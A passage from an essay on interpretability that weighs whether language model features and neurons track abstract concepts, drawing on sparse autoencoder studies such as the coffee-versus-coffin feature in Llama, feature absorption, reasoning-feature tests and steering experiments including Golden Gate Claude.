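| Item effect | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class effect | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

These shares ignore differences between sentences, which account for most of what varies from one token to the next.

The class effect looks like a good example of abstraction because it is almost independent of the particular word. Removing its direction left more than 99% of the item effect intact. A model could therefore use the class effect to mark any word as a verb without disturbing what distinguishes "walk" from "dream".

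But the model evidently also represents each word's verb use in a way specific to that word, in addition to the way shared across words. When the researchers removed both the item effect and the shared class direction, a classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90–94% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For subjects and objects, its accuracy was 80–84%.

Steering with a single direction can supply only the shared part of the difference between a word's two uses. For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the class effect, so less than half of the average squared difference lies along the direction that all the words share. Adding the verb direction to "walk" as a noun would probably still leave it some distance from "walk" as a verb, but Houghton and colleagues didn't try this. They measured what the activations contain, and the model may not use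 all of it.

Like the class effect, the interaction may partly reflect abstraction rather than memorised detail, since going for a walk and walking the dog differ in meaning, and a model with good concepts should represent the difference. Some of the interaction may also come from the architecture. The researchers trained small networks on artificial languages in which the item and class effects simply added up. They still detected an interaction in 45% of runs with the widest networks, although it was tiny. Their test would have given a false positive in about 5% of runs.

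They also had a good reason to look inside the models: a model's answers to familiar kinds of questions may not reveal whether it has learned abstractions. An exemplar model stores individual cases and generalizes by similarity, so it interpolates by design. Houghton and colleagues point out that its predictions can still make it look as if it has learned abstractions.

### Days of the week on a circle

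Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* describes networks in which the directions for the seven days of the week lie in one plane, so rotating an activation in that plane changes each day into the next. Researchers call a curved or multi-dimensional region like this a concept manifold.

In a simple example, the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 51.4°, Wednesday at 102.9°, and so on. A sparse autoencoder might learn a feature whose decoder direction points at Monday, and whose strength is how far an activation extends in that direction, minus 0.5, with negative results set to zero. The feature would have a strength of 0.5 on Monday, about 0.12 on Sunday and Tuesday, and zero on the other days. Its top-activating examples would all be about Monday, so people would label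 it "Monday". That label would be fair, but the feature covers only part of the circle and would not reveal the order of the days.

Steering with such a feature can have odd results. Adding one unit of the Monday direction to the activation for Wednesday gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday. Blending two familiar cases gives a sensible answer in between because the representation arranges the days in order.

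A fixed step works less well. The step from Monday to Tuesday is

$$(0.62, 0.78) - (1, 0) = (-0.38, 0.78)$$

Adding this vector to Tuesday gives a result closest to Wednesday, as we would hope, but adding it to Friday gives a result closest to Thursday, the previous day. A rotation of 51.4° takes every day to the next one, including Sunday to Monday. So a model could have a fully general representation of "the next day" and still respond badly when researchers steer it with one vector. The same representation includes both the days, which resemble Chollet's prototypes, and the rotation, which resembles one of his programs.

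The circle also complicates the definition of interpolation. The hull of the seven days includes the middle of the circle, but a point near the centre doesn't represent any day. A model can stay inside the hull by moving along the circle or by cutting across it, but only moving along the circle always leads to a meaningful point.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, cite work by Engels and colleagues on days and months as evidence that the overlap between features can reflect real relationships. In the example above, the directions for Monday and Tuesday overlap because the days are next to each other. They also argue that overlap matters only when both features are on. Their measure of interference between two features is

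$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often the features are on together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features that overlap heavily but never occur together don't interfere. Clamping one of them at every position would make them occur together whenever the other is on, so it could create interference that ordinary text never produces.

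One direction is too few in vision models as well as language models. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, a "rabbit" feature in vision models covers a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Goodfire has also published an animation of a walking wolf in which the activations move in step with the animal. A feature with one direction might capture the rabbit's ears and miss the rest of it. So even if each of a model's features is narrow, the model may still have a general concept.

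### Neurons that grow by resemblance

A model might also arrive at an abstract concept through a series of small steps between similar cases. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that many neurons develop this way. One neuron he describes first detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches.

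The essay is about the network's own neurons rather than the features of a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata thinks that most neurons have one central concept and that researchers, including him, were wrong to explain the confusing ones by superposition. The most famous of these, in the early image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it responds to a V shape they share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it.

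A neuron in a large language model seemed an even harder case. It mostly responded to "pr", but also to strings of Base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) and to some Bengali. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes an account of Cammarata decoding the strings and finding that they also contained "pr" words. A neuron that responds to the same letters in an encoded string ignores much of the surface detail, although "pr" is hardly an abstract concept.

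Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls the audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on how much weight weak activations are given. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

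In 2023, a project started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model interpretable. Mowshowitz objects that the figures behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to the same network, GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The network hadn't changed, so better tools or looser criteria must explain most of the increase.

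According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. The V-shape neuron shows how hard this is to settle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. It seems to be partly a matter of choice whether to count that as one concept or two.

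Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since someone can label most of a machine's parts without understanding how the machine works.

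If recursive generalization is real, similarity and abstraction are stages in the development of a single neuron. The neuron first responds to "iy", then to "diy", which is close in spelling, and then to "do it yourself", which is close to "diy" in meaning. Each step is to a similar case, yet the final phrase shares almost nothing with the original letters. But it isn't clear that the neuron ends up representing one concept. If it still responds to the "iy" in "Riyadh", it groups the name of a city with a phrase about home repairs. Under a definition of abstraction that requires the same representation across instances of a concept, it would then be hard to say which concept the neuron represents.

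Cammarata might reply that this is the wrong question. The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow". On this view, a neuron often controls which parts of the network become active, so we should ask what it lets through and what it blocks. Such a neuron could respond to similar cases, like a prototype, and still act as a step in a program. A neuron that responds to both Riyadh and home repairs would do no harm if other neurons distinguished between them.

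That reply makes combinations of neurons more important. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that we may understand part of what a neuron does but miss what it does together with others. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is still an open question, according to Newsroom America. His estimates are also about what neurons respond to, and a neuron with one clear trigger could still contribute to many different outputs.

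### How far a representation reaches

If a model can interpolate between learned representations, evidence for abstraction is not evidence against interpolation, and vice versa. Lindsey and colleagues' antonym experiment supports a representation shared by three languages, but the model may still choose its word by blending similar cases. Showing that a model blends similar cases also wouldn't show that it lacks concepts. In that sense, if the two are compatible, we no longer have to choose between them.

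The remaining, narrower question is how far a representation keeps working as inputs become less familiar. The two adding models in the earlier example both interpolate between totals, but they behave differently on 15 + 2. Someone who thinks language models have general concepts would expect them to resemble the first model, and someone who thinks they depend on familiar cases, the second. To solve 15 + 2, a model has to treat 15, at some layer, the way it treats the numbers it knows. Calling the step from the problem to the total interpolation as well doesn't explain why this should succeed.

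The answer probably differs from concept to concept. I expect many features work well beyond the examples used to label them but fail on cases nobody has checked. Houghton and colleagues' results suggest looking for such failures in words a model has seen only as nouns. The model can't have learned how such a word behaves as a verb, so it has to rely on what verbs share. Researchers could add the shared verb direction to these words and see whether the model then uses them correctly. If this worked only for words the model already knew as verbs, the direction would depend on details the model had learned word by word.

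The choice of test matters as much as the choice of feature, because a case may be new in one representation and familiar in another. A model that processes numbers as digits could solve 15 + 2 after training on numbers up to 10, because it would only need to add 5 + 2 and keep the 1 in front, and both steps are familiar. For 15 + 9, it would have to carry a 1 into a column that already contains a 1, which never happens in sums up to 10 + 10. The total, 24, is also larger than any total in its training. So 15 + 9 would be a much better test of whether the model had learned to add.

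## Do features track meanings or words?

A representation can work on unfamiliar inputs only if it depends on something they share with familiar ones. Two passages can share a meaning without sharing any words, so a feature for an abstract concept should be active whenever the concept is present, whatever the wording, and inactive when the usual wording appears without the concept.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with backtracking, which means giving up on one line of reasoning and trying another. If a backtracking feature is off when someone finds a route blocked and suggests going back without using the word "wait", that is a miss. If it is on for a request to wait by the entrance, which contains the word but no backtracking, that is a false alarm.

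Top-activating examples are bad at revealing when a feature activates on a word without the expected meaning, or misses the meaning when the word is absent. Suppose "wait" appears 1,000 times in a dataset, and 950 of those are in passages where someone changes a plan. If a feature responds equally to every "wait", its top 20 examples would include, on average, 19 cases of backtracking. A labeler would probably call it a backtracking feature and treat the one exception as noise. Backtracking without the word "wait" would never appear among the examples, because the feature doesn't activate on it.

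Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption* that most research on features has relied on such examples, and that even the more rigorous studies have usually measured false alarms but not misses. Claude 3 Opus rated only text that activated the bridge feature, so its ratings could not reveal misses either. To run the double test, researchers have to find or write passages that contain the words without the meaning or the meaning without the words, as Templeton and colleagues did on a small scale for the code error feature.

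### Coffee, coffins and caskets

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main Claude experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They used Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels.

A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on a paragraph about a café whether the paragraph was in English, German or Japanese, much as some of Claude's features respond to several languages. Across 16 test sentences, it was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. At −2, the model stopped mentioning coffee when describing a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. But the feature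 was inactive on the coffee terms "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema", and active on part of the nonsense string "njowdcoffeekd", so it may partly track spelling.

A feature in layer 29 had an even simpler label, "references to coffee", but turned out to detect the token "coff". It activated on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". In the café paragraph, it didn't activate even on "coffee", which is a single token.

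Ronge and colleagues then suppressed this feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model had previously continued with "coffin", but now it wrote "casket", which has the same meaning. Suppressing a feature for the concept of coffee should not have changed the continuation, and suppressing one for the concept of a coffin should have made "casket" less likely too.

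When the same feature was amplified with coefficients of 10 and 20, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with fluent sentences about coffee, including its smell and its effect on energy. A reader would not guess from these sentences that the feature detects a fragment of a word. Amplification probably makes the model write "coffee", and the model then continues as it would if a user had typed the word. Fluent text on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a meaning. The same is true of Golden Gate Claude's fluent text about the bridge, even though the bridge feature's response to photographs shows that it isn't just a word detector.

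The depth of the layer probably matters. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated which tokens each feature's decoder direction promotes. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features met this standard in the early layers, but more than half did in the last one. Late features are often specialised for producing particular tokens, so it is unsurprising to find one for "coff" at layer 29 of 32. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features met the standard. This is a weak test of meaning, since a feature that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" could pass it.

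But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Ronge and colleagues found similar problems in layer 18. One feature there had a label about the word "Morocco" and related concepts, but it also activated on "morsel" and "morals". When they amplified it, the model named Morocco instead of Algeria as a country in North Africa. With the same amplification, the model continued the prompt "My day starts" by writing about a morning routine. A researcher who had tried only the question about North Africa would have thought the label was right.

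Another feature in layer 18 was supposed to represent exposure to hazards or influential experiences. It activated on text about exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, but also on text about the exposure of a photograph. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about camera settings, the model wrote "way a picture looks" instead of "exposure", then listed shutter speed, aperture and ISO as before. This case is less clear than "coff", because a broad concept of exposure could cover both noise reaching an ear and light reaching a film. In a prompt about chemical experiments, suppressing the feature also removed the advice to wear protective glasses, although the published part of the original answer never used the word "exposure". It would help to know whether the feature activates when a sentence describes someone facing a hazard without using the word.

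### Features that matched their labels

Some features behaved as abstractions should. A feature for regret, mourning and sadness activated on "grief" and "sorrow" and more weakly on "ache". With this feature amplified, the model completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight". The completion is sad but uses none of the words in the label, so it is hard to explain as the effect of a list of sad words. A feature for lists turned a description of photosynthesis into a lettered list of pigments. A third feature, for hypothetical situations, made the model add conditional sentences to the same description. This is weaker evidence of abstraction, because the feature activated most strongly on "have" after "would", and conditional sentences depend heavily on those words.

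A feature can also fail to match its label without being a word detector. One feature, labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, did not activate on "coffee" alone but did activate after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Ronge and colleagues consider it too sensitive to context to interpret, at least under its current label. It might represent whatever someone is drinking, which is at least as abstract a concept as coffee.

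The labels also did a poor job of distinguishing features. Layer 18 had five coffee features, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten phrases to suit each label, such as "Latte art" for café culture. Only two of the five sets of phrases got their strongest response from the feature they were written for. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee". At a coefficient of 5, the one in layer 6 made the model repeat "coffee" incoherently, and the one in layer 19 made it write sensibly about coffee. The "coff" feature in layer 29 left the margarita in place. Another feature, supposedly for mentions of climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

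### Steering failures and chosen examples

Steering sometimes produced a neighbouring concept instead of the one in the feature's label. A tennis feature changed the completion of "My favorite sport is" from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5, but at 6 and 8 the first drink in the answer was tea. A feature for pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, and never to a pigeon.

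These directions may partly represent broader categories, such as birds or hot drinks. The soccer result could also be due to chance, because Ronge and colleagues used one random seed and published one short answer for each setting. Even without steering, their two published answers to "My favorite drink is" differ by the second sentence.

Ronge and colleagues also chose their examples, and they say they lacked the resources to be representative. A few clear failures are enough to support their main argument, which is that if failures are easy to find, the method isn't ready for situations where errors are dangerous. But we would need a random sample to learn how often features track meanings and whether the "coff" feature is typical. They also had to assume that features in a small open model resemble those in Claude.

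### Features for reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied something close to the double test to hundreds of features. Earlier researchers had looked for reasoning features by selecting those that were much stronger on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But reasoning text also contains more phrases like "let's break this down", so this method could select a feature that only detects such phrases.

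Ma and colleagues started with the same kind of comparison. They used 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the source of the reasoning text or the method of ranking features. In most of them, they ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between a feature's average activation on reasoning text and on ordinary web text, divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{web}}}{s}$$

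They kept the 100 top-ranked features in each configuration. For each feature, they found the tokens or short phrases that activated it most, then inserted a few of them into web text, typically three tokens in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the one with the largest effect.

In the 14 main configurations, inserting these tokens was enough to activate 45–90% of the features, counting effects as small as $d = 0.2$. Large effects ($d \geq 0.8$) occurred in 23–66% of the features. Features in two older Gemma 2 models were much less sensitive, and at most 8% showed a large effect.

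Inserting words into a passage is a reasonable way to test whether a feature tracks reasoning. Adding "therefore" to a passage about gardening doesn't turn it into an argument, so a reasoning feature shouldn't respond. The test would work poorly for a coffee feature, since adding the word "coffee" also introduces the concept, and even a perfect concept feature should respond to that.

Ma and colleagues then ran a harder test on up to 20 of the features that passed this one in each configuration, or 248 in the main experiments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the text that activated a feature most strongly and guessed what pattern the feature detected. It then wrote ordinary text that followed the pattern, to cause false alarms, and paraphrased reasoning to avoid the pattern, to cause misses. A false alarm counted if the feature reached more than half of its highest strength on reasoning text,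 and a miss counted if it stayed below 5%. None of the 248 features passed.

Gemini generated the hypothesis that one feature in Gemma 3 4B responds to first-person accounts with words like "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature was indeed on for a passage in which someone "first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans". It was also on for reasoning about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, but off for a paraphrase that described the same subtraction without "I" or "first".

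Some of the paraphrases are less fair tests. One is a plain statement about how machine learning benefits healthcare. It contains no reasoning, so a feature that tracks reasoning could reasonably be inactive on it. The standard was also strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each error, so a feature could be right about most ordinary text and still fail. The result is good evidence that none of these features tracks reasoning reliably, but weaker evidence that they respond only to phrases.

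Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. The model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with one feature and to 10.0% with another, and stayed at 26.7% with the third. We can conclude little from these results, because strong steering can damage a model whatever the feature represents.

### Why sparsity favours a verbal cue

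Ma and colleagues prove a theorem that suggests why autoencoders might learn phrases instead of reasoning. They divide the activation for a piece of reasoning into a verbal cue, such as "wait", and the reasoning itself. The cue always points in the same direction, while the reasoning varies so much from case to case that it is spread over many directions. The sparsity penalty applies to each active feature, which favors keeping one large component over many small ones. As the number of directions grows, the share of the reasoning that the autoencoder keeps falls exponentially.

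For example, suppose the cue and the reasoning each have length of about 1, and the penalty reduces every strength by 0.3 and removes anything smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7. If the reasoning varies over 4 directions, its typical size in each is 0.5, and about 35% of its squared length remains. If it varies over 100 directions, its typical size in each is 0.1, and only about 0.04% remains. The autoencoder then loses almost all of the reasoning, even though its dictionary contains the right directions. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK autoencoders.

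However, the theorem assumes that different cases of reasoning have no direction in common apart from the cue. If the model had one stable direction for reasoning, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the one for "wait". So the theorem explains how an autoencoder could miss a process that the model represents differently each time, but not how it could miss a simple abstraction that always uses the same direction. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders learn.

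### Feature splitting and absorption

An autoencoder can also split a concept that does have a stable direction. Chanin and colleagues studied this using the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check.

In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one general feature, as happened with San Francisco in Claude's larger dictionaries. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Either feature alone would fail a test for words starting with that letter, but together they do fairly well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a messier case in GPT-2 small, where at least ten features divided up a position attribute with only two possible values. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

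Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B looked like a good detector of words that start with "s", but it was off for "short", which the model can spell. A feature for "short" was on instead, and its decoder direction included part of the direction for "starts with s". When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. Ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with s" part, so the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

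The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the directions for "starts with s" and "short" each have length 1 and are at right angles. With a separate feature for each, both must be on at strength 1 to represent the word "short", and the penalty is proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. If the "short" feature's direction is instead the sum of the two, its length is $\sqrt{2}$, and that feature alone at strength 1 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty proportional to about 1.41. The autoencoder reduces the penalty by leaving the general feature off in the cases that a narrower feature covers.

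Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. But they tested only spelling, and their measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, so we don't know how often absorption affects features for meanings. If it does affect them, a coffee feature could fail to activate on "ristretto" because a narrower feature already includes the coffee direction. Ronge and colleagues didn't check whether this explains the gaps in their layer-18 feature.

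### Whether the fault lies with the autoencoder

Defenders of abstraction can reply that these failures come from the autoencoder rather than the model, which may hold an abstraction that no single feature captures. This is clearly right for first letters, since a linear probe trained on the same activations identified them better than the features from any of the autoencoders, so the activations did contain the information. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could similarly be spread over many features or take a nonlinear form.

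The best evidence for the reply comes from experiments that change the autoencoder but not the model. Wang and colleagues trained several autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, with the same training text and number of features. Autoencoders usually encode one token at a time, but theirs encode the average activation over 32 to 512 tokens, so single words matter less. After the researchers removed the cue words from examples of backtracking, an autoencoder that reconstructs these averages still detected 66% of the examples, while two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%.

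The model's activations therefore contained information about backtracking that didn't depend on the cue words, and the ordinary autoencoders had mostly failed to capture it. The 66% figure accounts for misses but not false alarms, so it covers only half of the double test.

A related autoencoder learned to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage. Wang and colleagues used it to match passages from the same document that shared few words. The right passage was among its top five choices 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level autoencoder.

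They also took a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary and used a blind test to check whether each feature's strongest examples shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. Only 17.2% passed in an ordinary token-level dictionary. Training the dictionary to reconstruct averages doubled the share to 34.8%, but about two thirds of the features still failed. Because the features were sampled at random, these results give a rough idea of how common such features are, which the chosen examples from Llama can't.

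The results can also differ between families of autoencoders. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features for single words across autoencoders trained on the same model. Removing such a feature stopped the model from producing the word with one family, but with another, other features compensated almost immediately. Features from Gemma Scope had a firmer causal role than those from Llama Scope. Ronge and colleagues used Llama Scope, so some of the failures they found might not occur with a different autoencoder.

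Groups of features may track a meaning better than single features do. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained autoencoders only on texts that implied a class of animal without naming it. It then compared the 32 strongest features for the word "fish" with the 32 most common features on texts that implied fish, and 23 were the same. For mammals, 15 were. Part of this overlap could come from features that are active on almost any text, but a group can track a meaning even if each feature in it misses some cases.

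The casket example also gives the reply some support. Something other than the "coff" feature must have led the model to a suitable word for the funeral. But "casket" is very common in sentences about funerals, so a model that only blended similar passages could have produced it.

These results are strong evidence against treating a labelled feature as one of the model's concepts, but much weaker evidence that the model has no such concepts. The reply also weakens the case for abstraction, because if a feature's failures are weak evidence about the model, its successes should count for less too, including those of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. And the reply becomes untestable if every failure can be taken to mean that the abstraction is somewhere else, just as the interpolation view becomes untestable if "similar" can mean anything.

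Researchers could choose a direction or a group of features in advance and test it on new passages that separate the words from the meaning. They could then suppress it and check whether the model stops writing about the subject or only stops using a particular word. If suppressing a group of features for coffins made the model avoid both "coffin" and "casket" but still let it write about coffee, that would be better evidence of a concept than fluent text from an amplified feature.

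## Does steering show how the model normally works?

Even if a feature were active exactly when a text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, amplifying it wouldn't show that the model normally uses it to write about the bridge. Golden Gate Claude shows how the model behaves when researchers amplify the feature to an extreme level. They need other experiments to find out whether the model uses the feature without steering.

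### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering almost always creates an activation that no prompt could produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved this under fairly general assumptions in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model can take only finitely many prompts, so its ordinary activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves an activation away from its original point, and the probability that it lands exactly on another of these points is zero.

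The theorem concerns exact matches, so it is less worrying than it sounds. A change of one part in a billion would usually produce an unreachable activation too, but it would not noticeably change the output. Whether steering shows how the model normally works depends on how the later layers respond.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods of altering activations, including sparse autoencoders, all shifted them away from their usual distribution. This can happen even when each part of the new activation is within its normal range. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on $(0, 0)$. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. Similarly,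 a bridge feature at an ordinary strength could still be abnormal while the model is processing a question about pelicans.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless shifts from "pernicious" ones. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a table of weights $W$, and the change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the layer computes exactly what it would have computed anyway. A pernicious shift activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that ordinary inputs never switch on. The hidden pathway may even produce the output that the researchers expected, in which case they will think they have confirmed their hypothesis.

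This could mislead someone. For example, two models might each have a bridge feature whose strength never exceeds 1 on ordinary text. In the first model, the tendency to write about the bridge equals the feature's strength $f$. In the second, the feature has no effect on the later layers until its strength passes 3, and the tendency is then $f - 3$.

| Strength of the bridge feature | Model that uses the feature | Model with a hidden pathway |
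|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (ordinary maximum) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 |

At a steering strength of 10, both models keep writing about the bridge. Ablation distinguishes them, because removing the feature from an ordinary passage about the bridge has an effect only in the first model. The second must write about the bridge without relying on this feature. Steering at a range of strengths also helps, because if a model normally uses the feature, the effect should begin within the feature's ordinary range.

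Neither test is conclusive. A model may use a feature even if removing it has no effect, because other features may compensate, as happened with single-word features in one family of autoencoders. And if steering has an effect only above a feature's ordinary range, the reason may be that a single feature has to make up for the absence of related ones, as Templeton and colleagues suggested.

### Anthropic's evaluation of 29 features

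In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published a more systematic test, *Evaluating feature steering*. It covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, with nine steering factors between −20 and 20. For all 29, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these factors are multiples of each feature's observed maximum, as in the original paper, Golden Gate Claude was steered well outside the range where accuracy held up.

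*Why Steering Works* (2026) models this kind of decline by assuming that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers become less reliable as steering moves an activation away from that surface. The assumption fits the results, but it doesn't show whether an effect inside the tolerable range comes from the model's normal mechanism.

Within that range, steering some features had the effect their labels suggested. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and doing the same with a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Other effects were harder to predict. Steering a feature for gender bias awareness raised the model's gender bias score by 10% but its age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature changed the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while an immigration feature changed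 it by only 4%. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active don't reliably predict what steering it does.

Unnatural activations could cause these side effects, and Anthropic acknowledged that steering may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. But when the researchers influenced the same political answers with prompts in a small comparison, the side effects were about as broad. A prompt can produce only activations that the model reaches naturally. Some of the spillover from abortion to immigration therefore probably reflects an association in the model itself, which it could easily have learned from people whose opinions on the two subjects go together. If so, a side effect can be better evidence of how the model works than of flaws in steering.

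The evaluation has clear limits. It used multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers for each, and 29 features out of millions.

### One feature at many strengths

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that researchers usually label a feature from its top-activating examples, steer it alone at one strength, and accept the label if the output fits. This covers one cell of a much larger grid, which also includes other strengths, several features at once, and random directions.

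They labelled one feature in a small Qwen3 model an AI self-disclaimer because it activated most strongly on sentences in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added different amounts of the feature's decoder direction. For comparison, activations at the feature's layer typically have a length of about 1,600 while the model reads the prompt and 840 while it writes.

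| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

We would expect amplifying a disclaimer feature to produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. At +500, the model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". Testing only at −1,000 would have made the label seem right.

However, the contemplative voice was mostly incoherent. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of recycled phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic checks, which look for very short answers and immediate repetition, flagged none of them. Other steering studies that rely on these checks could miss similar repetition.

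A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed it to −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of these answers were intact. But this suppressed the feature rather than amplifying it, and an autoencoder never gives a feature a negative strength. Once suppression has cancelled the feature's original strength, pushing further takes the activation into a region where the feature's label gives no basis for predicting the effect.

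The Qwen label may have been too narrow, as a defender of abstraction could argue. The feature might represent the model's reflection on its own nature, which produces a disclaimer at ordinary strengths and something more philosophical at higher ones. But the high-strength behaviour could also be a product of the unusual activation. Of the three Qwen features examined closely, two showed no such switch. One had a steadily larger effect as its strength rose, and the other just broke the model. An automatic screen of 50 features found no further convincing case. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common these switches are, and I don't think anyone can from this evidence.

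### Three features against random directions

Any large enough push may damage a model, so we can learn about a feature's direction only by comparing a push in that direction with pushes of the same size in other directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this with three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. They subtracted all three directions at once while the model answered six prompts. Three of the prompts were practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe.

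Some of the results looked like templates that nobody had filled in. One soup recipe kept its headings and listed the main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". The researchers counted such placeholder text in several conditions:

| What they pushed | Outputs with placeholder text |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, with a push of similar size | 1 of 90 |
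| 50 random directions, with pushes of similar size | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The random directions show that a push this large doesn't always produce placeholders, but they are a fairly weak control. Ordinary activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that vary most. A random push may therefore affect later layers less than a push along the feature, even if the feature has no particular meaning. The other sets of three features are a better comparison because those features were also active on practical text. Steering with them often damaged the output, sometimes more severely, but never produced placeholders.

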